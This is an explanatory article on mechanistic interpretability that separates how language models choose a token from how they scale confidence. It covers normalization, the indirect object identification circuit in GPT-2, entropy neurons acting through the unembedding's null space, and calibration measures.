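# Choosing a token and scaling confidence in mechanistic explanations of language models

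## How a hidden state becomes a next-token distribution, and what a circuit explains

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. These probabilities rank the candidates, and they can be concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks from their weights and internal activations. One of the field's best-known results explains why GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, ranks one person's name above another's. Since 2023, researchers have also described neurons, first in GPT-2 and later in other models, that mainly change how concentrated the probabilities are and have little effect on the ranking. An explanation of the ranking may therefore leave out part of how the model arrives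 at its prediction.

### From the residual stream to the logits

GPT-2 Small is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between token positions, and the MLP works on one position at a time. Each MLP has several thousand neurons, and each neuron multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by an activation that depends on the input. The computation at every position starts from a vector for the token and its place in the sequence, and every head and MLP adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Much later work takes this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

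In GPT-2 Small the residual stream has 768 entries per position. The prediction depends on its value $x$ at the last position, after the last layer has made its additions. The model first normalizes $x$. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed in *Layer Normalization* (2016):

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + b$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the entries of $x$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor above zero, $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

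If every entry of $x$ doubles, the centred vector and its standard deviation both double, so dividing one by the other gives the same result, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. The result therefore depends on the proportions between the parts of the residual stream, not on its overall size. A component that writes to the stream adds its own vector and also changes the standard deviation by which the model divides everything else.

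Many newer models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and has no learned bias $b$. When the mean of $x$ is already zero, the two methods divide by the same quantity. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that the rescaling, and not the recentring, was what made LayerNorm useful, and in their tests RMSNorm performed comparably while cutting running time by 7% to 64%. It discards size just as thoroughly: *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) includes a proof that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on $\gamma$ alone.

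Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Multiplying it by the normalized state gives one score per token, the logits $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the shared denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. The gap between two logits therefore fixes the odds between those two tokens, regardless of the other 50,255 logits.

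### Entropy and temperature

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum is about 10.8 with natural logarithms. Low entropy means the prediction is confident, not necessarily that it is right.

Softmax temperature is a direct way to change entropy. One divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before applying the softmax. Since division by a positive number preserves order, the ranking of the tokens stays exactly as it was. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show with a short proof, the entropy rises as $T$ rises. Towards infinite temperature the distribution approaches uniformity, and towards zero it collapses onto the top token, provided there is a single one. Three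 tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 make the effect easy to see:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

The same token is the most probable in every row, but the ratio of its probability to that of the second most probable token falls from more than seven to less than two.

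Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox for whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made it a standard fix for overconfident classifiers. Users of language models mostly set the temperature by hand to get more or less random text. A higher temperature raises the entropy of each next-token distribution, but Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that it also makes whole generated texts more diverse. In all these uses, someone applies the temperature outside the network, after the model has produced its logits. Whether trained networks contain a similar control of their own is an empirical question.

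### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the model's full computation that is primarily responsible for its output on some task. Its main example is the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which it calls the most studied language-model circuit in the literature. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The other candidate is "John", the subject of the sentence. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

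Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 Small implements roughly this rule with attention heads. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred and where. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary". They copy whatever name they attend to, so they raise the logit of "Mary".

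The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of which do the same jobs as others by different routes. One class, the Negative Name Mover Heads, works against the rest by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that these heads help the model hedge, reducing its training loss when it is wrong. They studied only attention heads and did not intervene on MLPs, layer normalization or the embedding matrices. Early checks suggested that the model can still do the task without any single MLP except the first, but removing all the later MLPs together destroyed its performance.

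The evidence for such an explanation comes largely from ablation, which means replacing a component's activation during a run to see how the output changes. The crudest replacement is a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results of this noisy, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average level of their input. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The mean preserves what is constant across these prompts, such as the fact that a head outputs some name, and removes what varies, such as which name. A third option, resample ablation, inserts the activation from one other prompt.

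A small effect after an ablation does not prove that the removed component was inactive, since other components may take over its role. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, began to copy the name instead.

"Performance" here means the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model favours the right name over the wrong one, and because of the softmax it equals the logarithm of the odds between them. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it favoured the right name over the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues used the same measure to judge their circuit, which keeps 87% of that difference when run on its own.

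Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. On a prompt with these average values, "John" would get a little over 1%, and about half of the probability would be on tokens that are neither name. The logit difference doesn't measure that half. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the subject again, the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, while the probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy at about 80%. The gap between that figure and 99.3% would make sense if the 2026 paper counts an answer as correct only when "Mary" beats every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John".

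### Neurons with large weights and little direct effect

The IOI work concentrated on attention heads, but Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed an unusual kind of neuron in the late MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer sibling of GPT-2 Small. In *VISIT*, they built a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph and labels each neuron with the tokens that score highest when its output weights are projected directly onto the vocabulary. The graphs showed that some neurons were almost always active. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but their projections onto the vocabulary were closer to uniform than those of typical neurons. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they add something like a constant bias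 to the residual stream. They ran no interventions to check this and did not connect the neurons with confidence.

A year later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron by examining neurons with large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights despite this presumably does something useful. Most of the large neurons they looked at just responded to the start of the text. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in one version of GPT-2 Medium, number 945 in the final layer, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. This was puzzling because a final-layer neuron can influence only the logits.

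Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron's activation to increasingly high values and compared the results with those for 20 randomly chosen neurons. Entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. They proposed that the neuron works through the final normalization, with an effect much like raising the temperature, and called it an entropy neuron. In the layer just before it, they found a neuron with almost exactly opposite output weights, and raising that neuron's activation lowered the entropy. They cautioned that forcing an activation does not establish that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, and that a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

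Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), including Belinkov and Gurnee from the two earlier papers, addressed that gap in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its average on ordinary web text, and separated the effect that passes through the final normalization's divisor from the effect that reaches the logits directly. The divisor made a large difference for the entropy neurons but no significant difference for randomly chosen ones. In some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the last of which uses RMSNorm, so these neurons are not specific to GPT-2 or LayerNorm.

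A standard way to find out what a component does is direct logit attribution, which projects the component's output through the unembedding, holds the divisor fixed, and credits the component with the resulting logits. An entropy neuron contributes almost nothing to these logits. Stolfo and colleagues pointed out that analyses that assume a fixed divisor would have missed the phenomenon, and a researcher who ranked components this way could easily discard a neuron that considerably affects the final probabilities.

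For the prompt about Mary and John, we can ask which token GPT-2 Small favours and how strongly it favours that token.

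## What counts as choosing a token and what counts as scaling confidence

Both questions concern the same list of logits, so separating them takes a definition. The first step is to centre the logits by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary from each one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. From here on, $z$ stands for the centred logits. Unless all its entries are zero, $z$ is the product of a length and a direction:

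$$z = s\,u, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}, \qquad u = \frac{z}{s}$$

Selection means fixing the direction $u$. Scaling means multiplying the length $s$ by a positive factor without turning $u$.

The ranking of the tokens depends on $u$ alone, but the log-odds of two tokens depend on both parts:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = s\,(u_a - u_b)$$

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" depends on the scale of the logits. GPT-2 Small's mean difference of 3.56 would drop to 1.78 if something halved all the logits.

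### Two ways to raise the entropy

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 3 and 1. Centring turns these into 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, a vector of length about 2.16 and direction (0.62, 0.15, −0.77). Halving the logits halves the length and keeps the direction. In the last row of the table, only the third logit changes, from 1 to 2.8.

| Logits | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy | Odds of first to second |
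|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 4, 3, 2.8 | 59.9% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 0.95 | 2.7 |

Halving the logits and raising the third logit both increase the entropy from 0.71 to 0.95 and keep the whole ranking, but only halving counts as scaling. Halving shrinks every gap between logits by the same factor, so the odds of the first token against the second fall. Raising the third logit leaves those odds unchanged and turns $u$ by about 32 degrees. A researcher who recorded only the entropy and the top token could not tell the two changes apart.

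The full distributions do show the difference. Mattei and Loureiro prove that multiplying the log-probabilities by a factor and renormalizing gives the same result as multiplying the logits by that factor. So one distribution is a rescaled version of another exactly when its log-probabilities are a straight-line function of the other's, with a positive slope. The slope is the scaling factor, and any scatter around the line comes from a change of direction.

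Values of $s$ are not comparable between different directions, so $s$ is not a general measure of confidence. For example, if the logits are 4, 3 and −10 and the last one is lowered to −20, the first two tokens keep probabilities of about 73% and 27%, because the third had less than one chance in a million to begin with. Yet $s$ grows from 11.0 to 19.2. The direction turns by less than two degrees, just enough to cancel the effect of the longer vector on the first two tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, most of them very unlikely in any given context, and those tokens can account for much of $s$ and $u$. A small angle between two logit vectors therefore does not guarantee that they differ mainly by scaling in any sense that matters to the output.

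### How scale affects entropy and training loss

Let a factor $\beta$ multiply $z$, so that $p_i = e^{\beta z_i}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[z]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[z] = \sum_i p_i z_i$ is the average logit under the model's own distribution. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ is the variance of the logits under the same distribution, $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$. Two terms cancel:

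$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}_p[z] - \mathbb{E}_p[z] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains the same derivation. A variance is never negative, and *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this one is zero only when the distribution is uniform. Increasing the scale therefore sharpens any non-uniform distribution. For the logits 4, 3 and 1, the variance is 0.44, so a 1% increase in scale lowers the entropy by about 0.0044.

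Training does not minimize entropy, however. It minimizes the cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually came next. For a single context, $-\log p_y = \log Z - \beta z_y$, and the derivative of this is $\mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y$. Averaging over contexts gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \overline{\mathbb{E}_p[z]} - \overline{z_y}$$

The loss is stationary when the true token's average logit equals the average logit under the model's own distribution. This point is a minimum because the second derivative is the average variance, which cannot be negative. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy distribution among all those that satisfy the same condition.

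Suppose that a model outputs the logits 4, 3 and 1 in many contexts, and that the first token comes next in 60% of them, the second in 30% and the third in 10%. The true token's logit averages 3.4, while the average logit under the model's distribution is 3.64. Centring would subtract the same amount from both. The model is overconfident because the second average is higher, so lowering $\beta$, the factor that multiplies the logits, from 1 reduces the loss. The loss is lowest when $\beta$ is about 0.61, where the probabilities are 59%, 32% and 9%. This change lowers the loss from 0.95 to 0.90 without changing the ranking of the tokens.

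So getting the scale right lowers the training loss, even if the order of the candidates stays the same. A model with a final normalization can easily adjust its scale by multiplying the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $b$ by the same factor. But a single factor corrects only the average over all contexts. The same condition applies within any group of contexts, so a model that is overconfident after repeated phrases and underconfident elsewhere would benefit from components that change $s$ according to the context. Researchers have proposed that entropy neurons do this.

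### Rival measures of selection

Experiments rarely measure the direction $u$. Stolfo and colleagues treat the top token as the model's prediction. They ablated each final-layer neuron in LLaMA2 7B and compared how often the top token changed with how much the entropy changed, over 4,000 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier tracked the rank of the correct next token. Direction is a stricter criterion than either. If $u$ stays the same, so does the full ranking, and if the ranking stays the same, so does the top token, but the reverse is not true in either case.

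Swapping the second and third logits in the example, to give 4, 1 and 3, changes the second most likely token, which matters to anyone who samples from the distribution. Looking only at the top token would miss this change, because the top token stays the same, as do its probability, the entropy and the gap between the two highest logits.

Near ties cause the opposite problem. With logits of 4, 3.99 and 1, the first two tokens have probabilities of 49.0% and 48.5%. Raising the second logit by 0.02 makes the second token the top prediction, although no probability moves by more than about half a percentage point and $u$ turns by a third of a degree. This shift adds as much to a count of changed predictions as a complete reversal does. Scaling alone could never cause it, but a component that mostly scales and also adds a little to one logit could. The share of top tokens that an ablation changes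 therefore depends partly on how many near ties the test text contains.

Scaling is also a poor way to settle a near tie. Making the first of those tokens ten times as likely as the second requires multiplying the original logits by about 230. If two tokens tie exactly for first place, no factor can separate them. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that as the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on all the tokens that share the highest logit.

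I don't think these cases show that the top token is the wrong thing to measure, because it is what a user gets when software always picks the most probable token.

 

Direction has the advantage that, together with $s$, it determines every probability, which neither the top token nor the ranking does, even with a scale.

### Rival measures of confidence

Confidence also has several measures. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, use the top token's probability, while Stolfo and colleagues use entropy. A third measure is the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. As the scale $\beta$ grows, the entropy falls, the margin grows in proportion, and the top token's log-probability rises at the rate $z_{\text{top}} - \mathbb{E}_p[z]$, which cannot be negative because an average never exceeds the maximum.

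Between distributions with different directions, the measures can disagree completely:

| Distribution | Top probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% on one token, 49% on another | 51% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 51% on one token, 49% spread evenly over 1,000 others | 51% | 4.08 | 6.95 |

The two distributions have the same top probability, but the first is far more confident by entropy and the second by margin. Entropy measures how unpredictable a sample would be, and the margin measures how much it would take to change the top token. GPT-2 Small's average of 49% for "Mary" is compatible with either pattern.

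### Soft-capping in Gemma 2

Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a step after the unembedding that preserves the ranking but is not scaling. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model replaces each final logit $o$ with

$$30 \tanh(o/30)$$

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out further away, so the capped logits stay between −30 and 30. The function always increases, so it preserves the order of the tokens. It also shrinks every gap between logits, which moves probability from higher-ranked tokens to lower-ranked ones, so the entropy can only rise.

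However, the cap shrinks some gaps by a larger factor than others. Logits of 2 and 0 stay almost exactly 2 apart, but logits of 20 and 18 end up 1.37 apart, which reduces the odds between the two tokens from 7.4 to 3.9. The cap therefore changes the direction of $u$. Its effect also depends on the mean of the raw logits, which does not affect a softmax on its own.

Multiplying the raw logits by a common factor greater than 1 can even lower the top token's probability instead of raising it. If raw logits of 20 and 18 double to 40 and 36, the capped values become 26.1 and 25.0, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.37 to 1.09. With no other serious candidates, the top token's probability falls from 80% to 75%. The decomposition into $s$ and $u$ therefore has to use the capped logits for Gemma 2, and a mechanism that rescales the raw logits does not necessarily scale the output.

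The cap affects interpretability experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares Gemma-2 with and without it, using the same weights and hidden states. With the cap, a formula for the largest effect of an intervention had a median error of 28% on tasks with two labels, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most, but not all, of Gemma-2's departure from a first-order approximation.

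### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* defines it as perfect when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the top prediction, $\hat{P}$ is its probability and $Y$ is the true answer. Of 100 predictions with a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To estimate the error from a finite sample, researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each bin out of $n$ in total:

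$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the top token's probability, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. A model with a low ECE also isn't necessarily useful. A model that ignored its context and always output the overall frequencies of tokens would have an ECE near zero, because its top token would always be the same and would be correct about as often as predicted.

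A model can also choose well but give badly calibrated probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier on a set of images in 100 categories. Fitting a single temperature cut the ECE to 1.3% and left the classification error unchanged at 27.83%. When the researchers allowed a separate factor for each category, the fitted factors were nearly equal, which suggests that the miscalibration in these classifiers was almost entirely an error of scale.

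Joshi and colleagues tracked accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across layers by applying the final normalization and unembedding to earlier states of the residual stream. On multiple-choice humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy levelled off around layer 26, while its ECE rose until about layer 28 and then fell. Calibration can therefore change while accuracy hardly does. Individual answers may still have changed, however, since new errors can offset new correct answers.

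Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a criterion that uses the whole distribution. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. They derive this from calibration of the top prediction by replacing the right-or-wrong score with log loss, then averaging over all inputs instead of requiring a match at each confidence level.

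At the best scaling factor, the average entropy equals the average loss. Entropy is $\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ and the loss is $\log Z - \beta z_y$, so their averages are equal when $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ and $z_y$ have the same average, which is the condition for the best scaling factor. In the example with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy was 0.71 and the loss 0.95 before the correction, and both are 0.90 after it.

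That equality holds for next-token predictions on a fixed set of contexts. Cao and colleagues measured entropy on text the models generated, where each new token becomes part of the next context. In base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but increased the loss on human text, as expected if training had already brought the scale close to its best value for human-written contexts. The best scale for predicting the next token of human text may therefore be too low for a long generation.

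### Confidence in words

A model can also write that it is "90% sure". Those words are selected tokens, each with its own probability, so a model could produce the "90" with a probability of only 30%. Cao and colleagues distinguish their subject from linguistic calibration, which concerns models whose wording sounds overconfident. Scaling the logits changes how likely a particular wording is to be sampled, but if the software always picks the top token, scaling cannot turn "90%" into "60%" at that step. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's stated confidence draws on the same internal signals as its next-token probabilities.

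## How normalization and the unembedding's null space rescale the logits

A component can rescale the logits without favouring any token if it writes to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to zero. These directions form the null space of the matrix. Split the final state $x$ into a part $n$ in the null space and a visible part $v$ at right angles to it. RMSNorm divides $x$ by its length over $\sqrt{d}$, so, if we leave out the learned vectors for now, the logits are

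$$z = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U(v+n)}{\lVert v+n\rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

The null part drops out of the numerator because $W_U n = 0$, but it still adds to the length in the denominator. A larger $n$ therefore shrinks every logit by the same factor. *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings* (Wendler, 2024) gives the same derivation and compares the result to a higher temperature. The same holds for LayerNorm.

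Suppose the visible part has length 8 and the null part has length 6, so by Pythagoras the whole vector has length 10. If a neuron raises the null part to 15, the length becomes 17, and the model multiplies its logits by 10/17, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.7. The table applies this to the earlier example with logits 4, 3 and 1.

| Visible part | Null part | Total length | Factor on the logits | First token | Entropy |
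|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 | 76.3% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 70.5% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 15 | 17 | 0.59 | 57.9% | 0.91 |

With the token frequencies assumed in that example, the loss was lowest at a factor of about 0.61, so raising the null part to 15 comes close to the optimum.

A growing null part can flatten the distribution without limit, but removing the null part can sharpen it by at most a factor of 10/8. A neuron whose contribution points against the existing null part shortens the stream and makes the model more confident. This would account for the pair of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, which have nearly opposite output weights and opposite effects on entropy.

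A small vector in the null space barely changes the logits if it is at right angles to the stream. Adding such a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10 increases the stream's length to 10.05, which shrinks the logits by only 0.5%. If the stream already has a null-space component of length 6, adding the same length in that direction increases the stream's length to 10.63 and shrinks the logits by 6%. A neuron that acts through the normalization divisor therefore needs either large output weights or an existing null-space component to add to. This may be why the known examples have such large weights.

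### Why the rescaling is only approximate

In a real model, the normalization multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of the learned vector $\gamma$ after dividing. Stolfo and colleagues fold $\gamma$ into the unembedding, and the argument still holds for the null space of the combined matrix.

LayerNorm adds the bias $b$ after the division, so the bias's contribution to the logits, $W_U b$, stays the same size when everything else shrinks. Suppose that in the logits 4, 3 and 1, the bias contributes 0, 1.5 and 0 and the residual stream contributes the rest. If the stream's contribution shrinks by a factor of 10/17, the logits become 2.35, 2.38 and 0.59, and the second token overtakes the first. So even a vector entirely in the null space can change the ranking. As the null-space component grows, the output approaches the distribution that the bias alone would give, which need not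 be uniform. LLaMA2 7B does not have this problem because it uses RMSNorm, which has no such bias.

The null space is also only approximate. A singular value decomposition factors the unembedding as $W_U = U\Sigma V^T$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and each singular value on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ is the factor by which the matrix scales one of them. An exact null direction has a singular value of zero. In a trained model, the smallest singular values are usually close to zero but not exactly zero, so a little of what a neuron writes along those directions reaches the logits.

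If an unembedding amplified visible directions 50 times as strongly as the effective null directions, raising the null part from 6 to 15 while the visible part stays at 8 would turn the logit vector by about 1.3 degrees. This is enough to reverse a near tie, but it would seldom matter when the top token has a clear lead. There is also evidence that the smallest singular directions affect the choice of token more systematically.

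LayerNorm subtracts the mean of $x$ before computing the divisor, so adding the same number to every entry of $x$ changes neither the logits nor the divisor. That direction of the residual stream is therefore exactly null but useless for scaling. To scale the logits, a neuron has to write to directions that contribute to the variance but barely contribute to the logits directly.

### Identifying entropy neurons by their weights

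To find candidates in the final layer of GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights and little direct effect on the differences between logits. They measured the direct effect with a quantity that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced. For a neuron with output weights $w$, it is

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{W_{U,t}\cdot w}{\lVert W_{U,t}\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

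where $W_{U,t}$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between that row and the neuron's output weights, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes a few particular tokens has a high variance. If it pushes all the logits by about the same amount, the variance is low, and the softmax cancels most of the push.

Low variance alone could mean that a neuron does nothing, so the size of its weights also matters. Six neurons in GPT-2 Small had unusually low variance and large weights. Their weights stayed large despite weight decay, which is a reason to test these neurons but doesn't prove that they do anything.

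### Separating the direct effect from the effect on the divisor

In Stolfo and colleagues' ablation test, replacing a neuron's activation with its average changes the final state from $x$ to $x^{-i}$. For the total effect, they let LayerNorm compute a new divisor from $x^{-i}$. For the direct effect, they kept the divisor from the original run. They measured each effect as the average absolute change in the loss:

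$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(x) - L(x^{-i})\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(x) - L(x^{-i};\ \text{original divisor})\bigr|$$

If a neuron has raised the null part from 6 to 15, ablating it reduces the length from 17 to 10 and multiplies the logits by 1.7. If the divisor stays at its original value, the logits do not change, because ablation leaves the visible part the same. The neuron therefore has a total effect on the logits but no direct effect. By contrast, a neuron that raises one token's logit keeps most of its effect when the divisor is fixed.

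Stolfo and colleagues compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer over 25,600 tokens of web text. Only the entropy neurons showed a substantial gap between the two effects.

They used $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, the share of the effect that disappears when the divisor is fixed, as a summary measure. They preferred this share to the absolute size of the effect through the divisor because a neuron with large weights can change the length of the stream considerably while also strongly promoting one token. Such a neuron would have a large effect through the divisor but would not be an entropy neuron.

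This share can be negative, so it is not a percentage of a fixed total. If a neuron's direct effect and its effect on the divisor partly cancel, fixing the divisor can make the change in loss larger, which makes the share negative. A high share also doesn't guarantee that the neuron scales the logits exactly in a model with LayerNorm. The share would be 100% in the example where the bias made the second token overtake the first, because the whole effect passed through the divisor.

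In LLaMA2 7B, which has no bias in its normalization, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of neurons whose effects depend heavily on the divisor. Ablating them changed the entropy but had little effect on the model's top prediction. This is what one would expect if the neurons mainly rescale the logits without changing their ranking, although it does not test whether the lower ranks stay in order.

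### The smallest singular values of the unembedding

The low variance of the entropy neurons was puzzling because the unembedding of GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, which leaves room for every direction of the residual stream to affect the logits. But its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits.

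Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the singular vectors and found that all six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this effective null space. They then computed, for every neuron in the final layer, the fraction of its weights that lies there:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^T w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the last $k$ singular vectors. In GPT-2 Small, with $k = 12$, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect through the divisor. A randomly oriented neuron would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. In LLaMA2 7B, with $k = 40$ out of 4,096 directions, a separate group of neurons also combined a high $\rho$ with a strong dependence on the divisor.

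Because $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, it can make a neuron look more confined to the null space than it is. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the part of the neuron's weights outside the null space still has 44% of their total length, since the squares of the two fractions add to 1. The result also depends on the choice of $k$. The drop in GPT-2 Small's singular values gives a natural cutoff, but where singular values decline gradually, the boundary of the null space is partly a matter of convention.

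Stolfo and colleagues suspected that dropout contributes to training leaving about a dozen directions almost unused. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, which favors storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the difference was larger among the ten or so smallest.

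This supports a link between dropout and the null space, but the comparison covers only the unembeddings of one pair of small models. Stolfo and colleagues did not show that the version with dropout had stronger entropy neurons, and they noted that such neurons could also arise without dropout.

### How an entropy neuron affects the loss

To test when a neuron helps, which absolute changes in loss do not show, Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the final layer. They set its activation to the average only when it was above average, which removes the neuron's extra activity without adding any.

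The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the active neuron reduced the spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern. The GPT-2 neuron also raises entropy on repeated text, where the model is especially confident.

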